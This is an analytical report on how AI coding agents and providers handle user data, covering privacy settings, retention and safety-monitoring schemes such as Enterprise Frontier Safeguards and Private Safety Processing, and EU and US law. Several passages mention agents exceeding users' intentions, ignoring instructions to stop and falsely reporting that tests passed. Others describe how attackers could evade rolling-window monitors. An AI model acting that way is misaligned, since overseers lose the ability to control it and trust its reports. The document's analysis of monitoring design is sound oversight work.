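| Grok Build: `/privacy` | Retention of coding data | What the program sent |
| Claude Code: telemetry, before the April fix | Usage metrics and access to the longer cache | Prompts and files sent to the model |
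| OpenRouter: training off | Use of providers that train on prompts | Use of providers that store prompts |

Users would be less likely to misunderstand what a setting controls if product improvement, training and safety monitoring had separate switches, each clearly labelled with the data it affects and the step it stops, such as uploading or training. For example, "do not train on my code" is a different choice from "do not upload files the agent has not opened". A company can still require some collection, but users should be able to tell that the switch does not stop it.

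Having more switches also makes it easier to misread which one is in force. wetlink, who was carefully testing the privacy controls, first reported that Grok Build ignored two settings in its configuration file, then discovered that environment variables left over from testing had overridden them. Grok Build's log recorded the source of the active setting, which helped resolve the mistake. Other agents could show users the same information in plain language, along with whether an administrator or the provider's server can override the setting.

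A preview of outgoing data, like GitHub CLI's logging mode, lets users check a setting without special tools. For an agent, a useful preview would show each upload's size and destination as well as its text. Such a preview would have made a 5 GiB transfer obvious, but a user could easily have read the Claude Code marker as just a date. The preview also has to come from the same data the program sends, or it may omit the transfer a user wants to find.

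Open client code lets outsiders look for such omissions. After SpaceXAI published Grok Build's code, Willison found remnants of the upload system, including a function that now always returned an error instead of uploading a session. The release was large, though, at 844,530 lines of Rust, and Willison used Claude Code to help examine it. Outsiders can also inspect a client without readable source code, as Thereallo did to find the Claude Code marker, but this is slower and requires specialist skills.

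Published code is good evidence only if it matches the program that people run. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build*, the company periodically copies the code from its internal repository and records the internal revision. Outsiders cannot use that record to confirm the match because they cannot inspect the internal repository. They can build the published version themselves, or compare it with the official program if builds reliably produce identical files. Neither method shows what the server will do with the data or which settings it will send later.

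Traffic tests can catch a change that leaves the program untouched, as cereblab's did on July 13. A good test first confirms that it can detect an upload, then compares the same task with the setting on and off. cereblab initially measured one process, saw almost no traffic, and concluded that Grok Build's large uploads had failed, but a separate process was sending the data. wetlink's checking script guards against this mistake by treating "not observed" as a failed check instead of a pass. Users also have to repeat the test after updates, and occasionally between them.

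Checking retention requires evidence from the provider's side. Planted prompts help, but they only detect someone visiting a planted address or trying a planted key. A provider could store every prompt for years and still pass the Dragos test if nobody did either.

The size and timing of the test matter too. Two million prompts spread evenly over 2,000 routes would be about 1,000 per route. If a system used the bait in 0.3% of requests, independently each time, 1,000 prompts would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. But attackers at one breached provider took everything sent during a few short periods. Fewer prompts spread over several months might have caught them even if 1,000 sent in a single afternoon could have missed them.

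OpenRouter is adapting the Dragos method for continuous testing, and endpoints that lost their ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. That gives providers a reason to keep their promises after public attention has moved on. But an auditor would need access to a provider's storage systems, logs and backups to find data that the provider stores and never uses.

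## Required retention and monitoring in customer-held storage

Until June 2026, large firms could often negotiate zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic then withdrew that option for its most capable models. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI were offering these firms a compromise in which software monitors stored conversations that the provider's staff are not supposed to read.

### The June rule

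On June 9 Anthropic began requiring all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and pose a higher risk if misused. The list has grown with each release, and on November 9 Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's other models kept their existing terms.

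Anthropic said it required retention because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Customers' negotiated zero-retention agreements no longer covered traffic to these models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that there was no opt-out. A firm could still refuse by staying on older models, but it gives up more as the gap between old and new models widens.

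Anthropic applied retention to a whole workspace, a division of a company's account, so individual programmers could not choose it for themselves. An administrator had to turn it on before anyone in the workspace could use Fable. The customer's other workspaces kept ZDR. Claude Code used the setting of the workspace or cloud account it ran under. Microsoft Foundry customers with ZDR needed a separate Azure subscription for the new models.

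By default, no Anthropic employee could read the conversations retained under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, for instance when an automated system had flagged the content, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Eligible organisations could also add their own encryption keys.

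That was not enough for many regulated firms. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection rules. Anthropic said more mildly that many customers understood the value of retention but found it difficult to use models that required it. Even a firm that trusted Anthropic completely would have to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits if it let Anthropic store its sensitive data.

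### A compromise within twelve weeks

On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for misuse across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. OpenAI noted that providers of some recent frontier models had required customers to let them retain sensitive content, evidently a reference to Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September.

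A day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic would let customers keep the data on their own infrastructure. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had been working on this with more than 100 customers. So the work had probably begun before the preview, although competition may have affected when Anthropic discussed it publicly.

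Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, twelve weeks after the June rule took effect. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* explains that customers who use EFS must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. CX Today's headline, which said the company had dropped its retention requirement, therefore overstated the change. Customers without EFS remain subject to the 30-day rule unless they qualify for a temporary exemption.

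Under that exemption, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR while they move to EFS. Anthropic limits the exemption to a customer's own internal business applications, though providers of some products built on Claude may extend it to their eligible business customers. Live safety classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

The exemption weakens the argument for the June rule. If detecting serious misuse requires comparing requests over time, Anthropic has knowingly given up the ability to detect it among some users of its strongest generally available models. It may have judged that misuse was unlikely among vetted companies using Claude internally. That is plausible, but then monitoring those companies was less valuable than a rule without exceptions had implied.

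EFS entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on the 24th.

### Private Safety Processing

PSP lets automated systems examine related interactions together, so someone has to store those interactions. In the version that preserves ZDR, the customer provides and controls the storage.

When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the content to appeal a decision or help with an investigation.

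In August, OpenAI also described a second version, in which it would store the content but the customer would control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. The developer documentation now lists Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", in which content stays in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. These logs may include flagged content and a sample of other requests.

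OpenAI reserves the right to put specific customers on Private Retention by making particular models ineligible for ZDR. It promises advance written notice but does not limit this power to cases of suspected misuse. Staff cannot review the content unless the law requires it. That exception suggests OpenAI may have a way to decrypt the logs, and the description of Private Retention doesn't repeat the August promise about customer-controlled keys.

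For severe risks, OpenAI can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read content flagged by classifiers. A customer approved for ZDR can therefore still have content stored on OpenAI's servers in either of two ways, only one of which normally prevents employees from reading it.

Some features, such as OpenAI's `/v1/agents` interface, are not eligible for ZDR. OpenAI keeps data stored there until the customer deletes it. Even on eligible interfaces, prompt caching may leave encrypted intermediate data from the model on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours.

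### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the beta version of EFS. For a customer that uses its own storage and keys, it works as follows:

1. *Store.* Prompts and outputs go to the customer's account on Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, and the customer encrypts them with its own keys. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
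2. *Scan.* Automated systems read the stored conversations and look for patterns across requests. Besides deliberate misuse, they look for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.
3. *Report.* If the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that gathers the company's other security alerts.
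4. *Investigate.* The team can then look up the conversations in its own storage and decide what to do.

Who runs the software depends on where the customer buys access. On Amazon Bedrock and on deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves its environment. Those customers have to trust Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, with the monitoring. Microsoft Foundry was not yet supported in late November.

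Anthropic offers its strongest privacy protections as three separate opt-in controls: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A business that uses Fable and takes no action gets ordinary retention by default, and Anthropic's reviewers may read flagged conversations. Research on defaults suggests that some eligible firms will leave the protections off because nobody has set them up. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for moving data in and out.

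The software analyses a rolling window of traffic, and The Stack reports that customers can set their own retention policies. The software cannot search further back than the records a customer keeps. If a customer kept 30 days of conversations and an attacker took one step every five weeks, the records would never contain two steps at once.

In December Amazon announced an arrangement that moves the model, as well as the records, to the customer's site. *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes Claude models running on equipment that Amazon operates inside a customer's own data centre, where model providers, including Anthropic, have no access to customers' content. The models available include Claude Opus, which is not subject to the 30-day rule. If Anthropic offered Fable this way, Amazon or the customer would presumably have to run any monitoring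 of stored conversations on site.

### Who holds the data and who sees the alert

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service ask where the provider stores it, how long it is kept, and what the provider does with it. The new systems store ZDR customers' data, which previously wasn't stored, in the customer's own account. The table shows PSP in its ZDR version and EFS with all three optional controls turned on.

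| | Ordinary retention for Anthropic's covered models | Plain ZDR | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Nobody at the provider, with exceptions | Customer | Customer |
| Who controls the keys | Provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | No stored text to encrypt | Customer | Customer |
| What software can examine | At least 30 days of requests | Each request as it arrives | Related requests | A rolling window of requests |
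| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | Provider | Customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | Customer |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Provider, if an exception lets it keep the text | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer |

Providers also keep some data under plain ZDR. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it discards the conversation. OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images also applies under both versions of PSP, because US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material.

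PSP and EFS also create a copy of the agent's conversations that would not exist under plain ZDR unless the customer already kept its own logs. Many regulated firms keep such logs. For firms that don't, a month of conversations becomes another store of secrets that the firm must protect from intruders and that a court might order it to hand over.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research said that Anthropic and OpenAI differed over evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a system that sends the alert to the customer as well.

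### When the customer ignores the alert or caused it

Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a company's API key, the company's security team knows which projects and working hours are normal and can cancel the key within minutes. That team is also well suited to handle an agent that has accessed the wrong database. Anthropic's reviewers would know much less about either situation. Companies also restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic says this is why many customers wanted their own staff to do the reviewing.

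An employee who misuses the model is a harder case. That employee is unlikely to control the alert queue at a bank, but may be the only person who reads it at a ten-person firm.

If the firm itself is responsible for the misuse, the alert warns the wrongdoer. The app studio that used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles would have learned from a Safety Case that its traffic looked suspicious, and could have changed its methods. Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement systems would still apply, but earlier cases show that such checks can miss misuse spread over many conversations.

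OpenAI's version handles this better because the company learns that something has happened, even without seeing the text. But it learns only the category and severity, which gives it little to act on. Suppose OpenAI receives a severe cyber alert about a security firm that tests clients' defences. Suspending the account could halt legitimate work, while waiting could let a real attack continue. OpenAI can ask the firm for the relevant conversations, but a guilty customer can refuse or send a misleading selection.

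Anthropic's September announcement does not specify whether the company also receives a notice when EFS flags a customer. Neither company's announcement sets a deadline for customers to respond to alerts. A provider could address ignored alerts without reading the stored content, for instance by requiring the customer to record an outcome for each severe case and restricting access if it repeatedly fails to do so. This would catch an overworked security team more reliably than a dishonest one, which could record "false alarm" every time.

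A customer that controls the storage might delete the evidence. The provider could keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would let it detect missing or altered conversations without seeing their contents. The provider would still need a rule for how to respond, since accidental and deliberate deletions would look the same.

Customer-held storage may also miss attacks that are spread across several companies. Both providers say their systems compare activity across accounts, but neither announcement explains whether the software can compare one customer's traffic with another's. The biology platform that Anthropic banned kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR. If each partner had held its own records and alerts, each might have seen only what looked like an ordinary scientific customer.

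Vetting reduces all these risks, because both companies decide which customers are eligible. A large hospital is much less likely to commit fraud than an anonymous account holder. But a provider that relies on vetting should recheck its customers periodically, especially those that resell access.

### Learning from mistakes without the text

Reviewers at a provider see alerts from many customers, so they learn how real attacks differ from harmless oddities. When each firm reviews only its own alerts, that experience is divided among the firms. Suppose 1,000 firms each receive 20 false alerts a month, and together they have 20 real cases a month. An average firm would see one real case every 50 months, after dismissing about 1,000 false alerts, while a central team would see 20 real cases every month.

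A security analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alerts may only glance at the next one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. Gogia says similarly of OpenAI's system that zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

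The provider also has less data for improving its monitoring. Under EFS, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners use the stored conversations to train models or classifiers, and their staff cannot read a false alert to see what went wrong. OpenAI can learn from content that customers choose to share, but this data is biased by who chooses to share it. OpenAI would hear much more about false alarms than about missed attacks, because an innocent customer whose account has been suspended has a strong reason to appeal, while nobody appeals a missed attack.

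An agent may misbehave because of a fault in its model, which only the provider can retrain. One of OpenAI's examples of misbehaviour is an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. But the evidence is in the customer's storage, so a company could stop its own agent, close the case and never tell OpenAI, leaving other customers exposed to the same fault.

Smaller deceptions may not produce an alert. Anthropic lists serious signals, such as attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. An agent that falsely reports that tests passed probably won't trigger a search designed for those, so a provider that wants to study such behaviour still needs transcripts from volunteers or its own staff.

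Providers can recover some of this knowledge in other ways. With a customer's permission, they could run staged attacks through its account and count how many the software detects. They could also ask customers to mark each alert as real or false, without attaching any text, and compare the totals across firms. Staged attacks test only techniques somebody has thought of, and the totals would depend on how carefully each firm investigates, but either method would be better than assuming the software works.

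### Checking that staff cannot read the text

Customer-controlled keys protect the stored copy, but the provider's computers still handle readable text because the model has to process the prompt and the monitoring software has to read the conversation. Customers can usually check a log to see when a service has used their key, and they can withdraw permission. The log entry would show that the provider's system decrypted a file, but not whether a person looked at the result.

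For this reason, Gogia considers verification a harder problem for OpenAI's design than feasibility. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that technology can provide stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali discusses two relevant techniques in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets someone check remotely which program is running there.

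Together, they could let a customer confirm that only an approved monitoring program had received its key. The customer would still need to know what the program does, including what it puts in the alert. A badly designed program could leak text through an alert that is supposed to contain only a category. Somebody also has to inspect each update before customers can rely on it. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges, and all three create pressure to make exceptions. During a serious attack, for instance, investigators will want to read the conversation immediately.

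Amazon says that its on-site systems give its operators no access to the chips that run the model, and that Bedrock offers the same protection while a model is answering. Both claims are Amazon's descriptions of its own products.

Outside experts could test such claims, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an independent audit of PSP or EFS. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. That work could show whether a monitor catches what it should, but showing that employees cannot read the text would separately require access to the system's permissions, keys and logs.

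### Who negotiated the terms

Large companies had considerable influence over EFS. Anthropic says its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally systemically important. One group it worked with represents security chiefs from the largest US banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citi. Eight of the group's members helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data.

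Those firms won control over storage, keys and human review, but not the right to refuse monitoring, apart from the temporary exemption. In a statement that Anthropic published, Wells Fargo described an arrangement in which the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Because the firms negotiated their terms, their consent is more informed than a click on a pop-up. They also consented for other people, since a bank's prompts may contain details about employees and clients who took no part in the talks.

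This arrangement has never covered consumers. The June rule did not change consumer plans, because Anthropic already retained consumers' conversations, including those in Claude Code. OpenAI's PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, according to The Next Web. Consumers can refuse to let Anthropic train on their conversations, and *Anthropic Privacy Update* adds that the company will not use deleted conversations for future training. Refusing training or deleting conversations does not let consumers hold the data themselves or prevent a safety review.

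A freelance programmer and a bank can therefore use the same Fable model for equally confidential work under very different terms. A small business can use Fable under the standard 30-day rule, but to use EFS it must qualify and be able to run the storage and review the alerts.

Some of this difference is reasonable. Providers know much less about most consumers than about a vetted bank, many of the published misuse cases involve consumer accounts, and an alert about fraud is useless if it goes to the person committing it. These are good reasons for the provider to receive the alerts from consumer accounts, but they don't explain why consumers should get less information about who has read their conversations. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations audit logs that show access to their data. It could offer individuals a similar record, delayed where necessary to protect an investigation.

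## What the law requires of a default

Which defaults are legal in the EU depends on why a company wants the data and whether it takes the data from the user's device or already holds it on a server. US law leaves companies much freer to choose the default.

### Consent and preticked boxes

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. A coding transcript nearly always contains some, if only a name in a folder path. The controller needs one of six legal bases for each use of the data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act.

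In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), usually called *Planet49*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a preticked box meets that standard. The entry form for Planet49's 2013 online lottery had a preticked box that allowed the company to place cookies and follow entrants across its advertising partners' websites. A German appeal court had accepted the box because users would realise they could untick it.

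The CJEU held that failing to untick a pre-ticked box did not count as consent to the cookies. The person may not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box, so nobody can tell afterwards whether they agreed. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent either, because consent has to relate specifically to the use in question.

An opt-out cannot count as consent under the GDPR, so a provider that trains on transcripts until the user objects needs another legal basis. An active choice can count as valid consent if neither answer is preselected and the user knows what they are accepting, including how long the company will keep the data and who else will receive it.

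Consent is also a poor legal basis for required monitoring. Article 7(4) of the GDPR casts doubt on consent when a company makes a service conditional on consent to processing data that the service does not need. The CJEU did not decide how that applied to Planet49's lottery, because the German court had not asked. And because people can withdraw consent at any time, a fraudster could accept monitoring to open an account, then withdraw consent before committing fraud.

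### Legitimate interests

A company can process personal data without consent if it relies on "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains this basis in *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft. The controller has to meet three conditions:

1. The controller or a third party has an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and current.
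2. The controller needs the data for that interest, and could not reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

The controller must carry out this assessment before it starts processing the data, and must do so separately for each purpose, so a provider cannot justify product analytics by citing fraud prevention.

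Safety monitoring easily meets the first condition. The GDPR's recitals list fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Third parties' interests also count, so a provider can rely on the interests of people its customers might defraud.

The second condition is harder to meet. A provider will struggle to show that it needs a month of stored prompts if live screening alone catches nearly all misuse, or if monitoring in customer-held storage works as well as monitoring by the provider. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing may weaken the legal case for provider-held retention wherever customers could use them instead. The missing figures on what each method catches also matter here, because the controller must be able to justify its assessment.

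For the third condition, the EDPB considers the kind of data, its effect on people, what they would reasonably expect, and any safeguards. National Law Review reports that the EDPB warns that some security measures involve extensive and possibly intrusive analysis of what people write, which affects the balance. Scanning every agent transcript is such a measure. Short retention, restricted access and a prominent notice would help the provider meet this condition.

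Product analytics is harder to justify on the basis of legitimate interest. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could justify tracking Facebook users on the scale at issue. Counting failed requests on a server is far less intrusive and could well be lawful, while training on whole transcripts is much closer to the tracking in that case.

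People whose data a company processes on the basis of legitimate interest have a right to object, which is weaker than an opt-out switch. They must give reasons relating to their own situation. The company then has to stop processing their data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override those reasons. Hogan Lovells' *New rigorous but practical EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for consultation* notes that this test is stricter than the original balancing test and that the company has the burden of proof.

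A company could rarely show compelling grounds for counting the clicks of someone who objects, so in practice it might as well give everyone an opt-out setting. It could probably refuse a suspected fraudster's objection to misuse monitoring. A journalist protecting a source would have a much stronger claim, and the company would have to answer it individually.

Companies also cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process data about health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. A provider cannot know in advance which transcripts will contain sensitive data, such as a forgotten medical record in a user's Documents folder. Filters reduce this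 problem, but it remains one of the weaker points in the legal case for storing everyone's sessions.

### Reading data from a user's device

A separate rule, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, applies before anything leaves the user's computer. It requires consent to store information on someone's device or to read what is already there. Consent is not required if this is done solely to transmit a communication, or if it is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

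This rule, often called the cookie rule, protects any information on a device, whether or not it is personal data, as the CJEU confirmed in *Planet49*. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent* (2023) reports that the EDPB counts laptops as covered devices and applies the rule to some local processing when the results leave the device. According to Fox Rothschild's *A cookie is not just a cookie* (2023), the rule also applies when a company instructs the device to send the information automatically. Both reports describe a draft, but Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) says the October 2024 version contains minimal changes.

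If a user asks a command-line coding agent for a diagram in the README, the agent has to read the README, so doing so is strictly necessary under the rule. Grok Build uploaded a whole repository when the user had asked only for the reply "OK", which was not strictly necessary.

Usage metrics are not exempt from the consent requirement, because the tool works without them. Under the EDPB's interpretation, a command-line tool needs the user's consent before it reads counters or a device ID from a laptop and sends them to its maker. That would apply to GitHub CLI's telemetry and to the opt-out system that Russ Cox first proposed for Go. No court appears to have ruled on telemetry from command-line tools, and many companies leave it on by default in Europe.

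Cox defended opt-out by arguing that Go's reports were minimal and harmless. Those are good arguments under the GDPR's balancing test. But the exceptions to Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive depend on whether the requested service needs the data, so a counter isn't exempt just because it is harmless.

According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the ePrivacy rule governs access to the device, and the GDPR governs what happens to personal data afterwards. A prompt reaches the server because the user asked for an answer, so scanning it there for fraud is mainly a GDPR question, and legitimate interests may be a sufficient legal basis. Oddly, a provider may therefore need consent to collect an anonymous crash count from the device, but not to run a classifier on the entire conversation.

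### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted to move the cookie rules for individuals' personal data into the GDPR and make websites obey a consent signal that users set once in their browser.

On October 21, 2026, the member states' governments agreed on a different position in the Council of the EU. They deleted both of the Commission's new articles and kept the consent rule in Article 5(3), with six exceptions (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*). Two resemble the existing exceptions, and the other four cover counting a service's own audience, measuring audiences for media, technical security, and measuring advertisements matched to the page on screen. Access must be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" the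 purpose, and the company may not reuse the data for anything else.

Two of these could matter for coding agents. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the conditions for audience counting: the data must be anonymous and aggregated, and the provider may not share it with third parties or combine it with other data. Go's weekly totals come fairly close to meeting these conditions, although it is unclear whether a count of internal errors measures an audience. GitHub CLI's records of individual commands, tied to a device ID, would almost certainly not meet them.

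The security exception covers the service and the user's device. Claude Code's check of a website's hostname against a blocklist would probably qualify, and so would a check for stolen credentials. A romance scam threatens neither the service nor the device, so the exception probably wouldn't cover reading data from a suspect's computer. Anthropic's hidden marker for unauthorised resellers would be a harder case, since it protected the company's business more than its technical security.

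The Council would also require a one-click way to refuse. A site would then have to wait four months before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). A similar limit on developer tools would slow the repeated requests that opt-in telemetry depends on.

Cornelißen reports that the Council would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems using data already on the server. Many providers already rely on legitimate interests for training, but whether this is legal has been disputed. Companies would still have to meet the balancing test, and people could object to AI processing whatever its legal basis.

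None of this is law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it has to negotiate with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. The text would give countries 24 months after it takes effect to change their national laws, so that deadline could not fall before 2029. Until then, companies have to work with the two existing exceptions.

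### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some logging and monitoring, but most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and systems that are safety components of regulated products such as machinery, or are such products themselves.

These duties were due to start for the first group on August 2, 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that on May 13 member states confirmed a deal to amend them, and Cornelißen notes that the new deadlines have been in force since July. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

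| Duty | Who must do it | Systems covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the system to log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | High-risk | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | High-risk | Same |
| Monitor the system in use and report risks to the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk | Same |
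| Tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work (Article 26) | Employer | High-risk | Same |
| Collect and analyse performance data after release (Article 72) | Provider | High-risk | Same |
| Reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Model provider | General-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 |

An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, because writing software is not on the list in Annex III. It could become high-risk if a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) used it to rank job applicants. A separate AI system that read programmers' agent logs to judge their performance could also be high-risk, because the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers.

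Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and follow how the system operates. These logs need not be full transcripts. The six-month minimum for keeping them is much longer than the 30 days that providers commonly keep prompts. A bank that built a high-risk system on a model with zero data retention (ZDR) would have to keep the required logs itself. Data protection law can shorten the six-month period, and the AI Act does not exempt anyone from the GDPR.

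The duties on general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act does not require these providers to read customers' sessions. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to monitor their models after release, but the code lists user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging as possible methods, so a provider could follow it while keeping much of its transcript collection opt-in.

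### Wiretap and frontier-AI law in the United States

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication in transit, with two relevant exceptions. Interception is lawful if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A communications provider may also intercept messages when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property.

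A company that runs a model has a good argument that it is a party to the communication, since the user sends the prompt to it. It can also obtain consent through its terms of service, without a separate click for monitoring, so required monitoring is much easier to defend than in Europe. The self-protection exception would cover a search for stolen API keys, but it is less certain to cover a search for scams whose victims have no relationship with the company, so consent is the safer basis.

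Consent to monitoring for one purpose may not cover another. In a 2013 ruling on Gmail, a federal court in California held that accepting terms that let Google screen content for objectionable material would not amount to consenting to scans of emails for targeting advertisements and building profiles. A provider that discloses only safety monitoring would risk a similar ruling if it used the same scans for marketing.

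California's wiretap law generally requires every party's consent, which matters when an agent handles messages from people who never accepted the provider's terms. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called other companies' customer service lines sued Google over its software that processed the calls. A federal judge let the case continue, partly because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its AI models. On that reasoning, a contract that firmly rules out training gives the provider some protection against wiretap claims.

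State laws on frontier AI require developers to report certain safety incidents, but they do not require monitoring. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

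SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but an agent lying to a customer about its tests would not qualify. Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer that monitors less will have less to report.

The law affects monitoring indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If such a developer promises in its framework to monitor for misuse, the state can enforce that promise, but the developer decides whether to make it.

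### A firm in Germany

Suppose a software firm in Germany buys a business subscription to a coding agent for 200 developers. The firm decides why its staff use the agent, so it is the controller for the data handled in their ordinary work. The provider is its "processor", which handles that data on the firm's instructions under a written contract.

A provider that decides by itself to keep prompts for its own purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy or training on them, is probably a controller for that use, whatever the contract calls it. JD Supra's *Updated EU data transfers guidance* describes a related rule, under which a processor that breaks the controller's instructions becomes a controller for that processing. The firm also needs its own legal basis for handing over its employees' data.

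An employee's consent is an unreliable basis for collecting transcripts. Under the GDPR's recitals, it is doubtful that consent is free where one side has much more power. Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires courts to consider an employee's dependence on the employer, though consent can be free if the employee gains something or both sides want the same thing. A developer whose manager asks everyone to share transcripts can hardly say no. Consent is more believable if the agent asks privately, the manager cannot see the answer, and refusing has no consequences. Even then, the developer can agree only for their own data, and the firm would have to authorise the release of its code.

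Silence does not count as consent to monitoring. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on an employer that had told staff it would log their internet traffic and use of its systems, and had asked anyone who disagreed to say so. The employer then installed a keylogger, which recorded a web developer's every keystroke. The court did not treat the developer's failure to object as consent. It held that the employer could not use such covert surveillance without a concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct.

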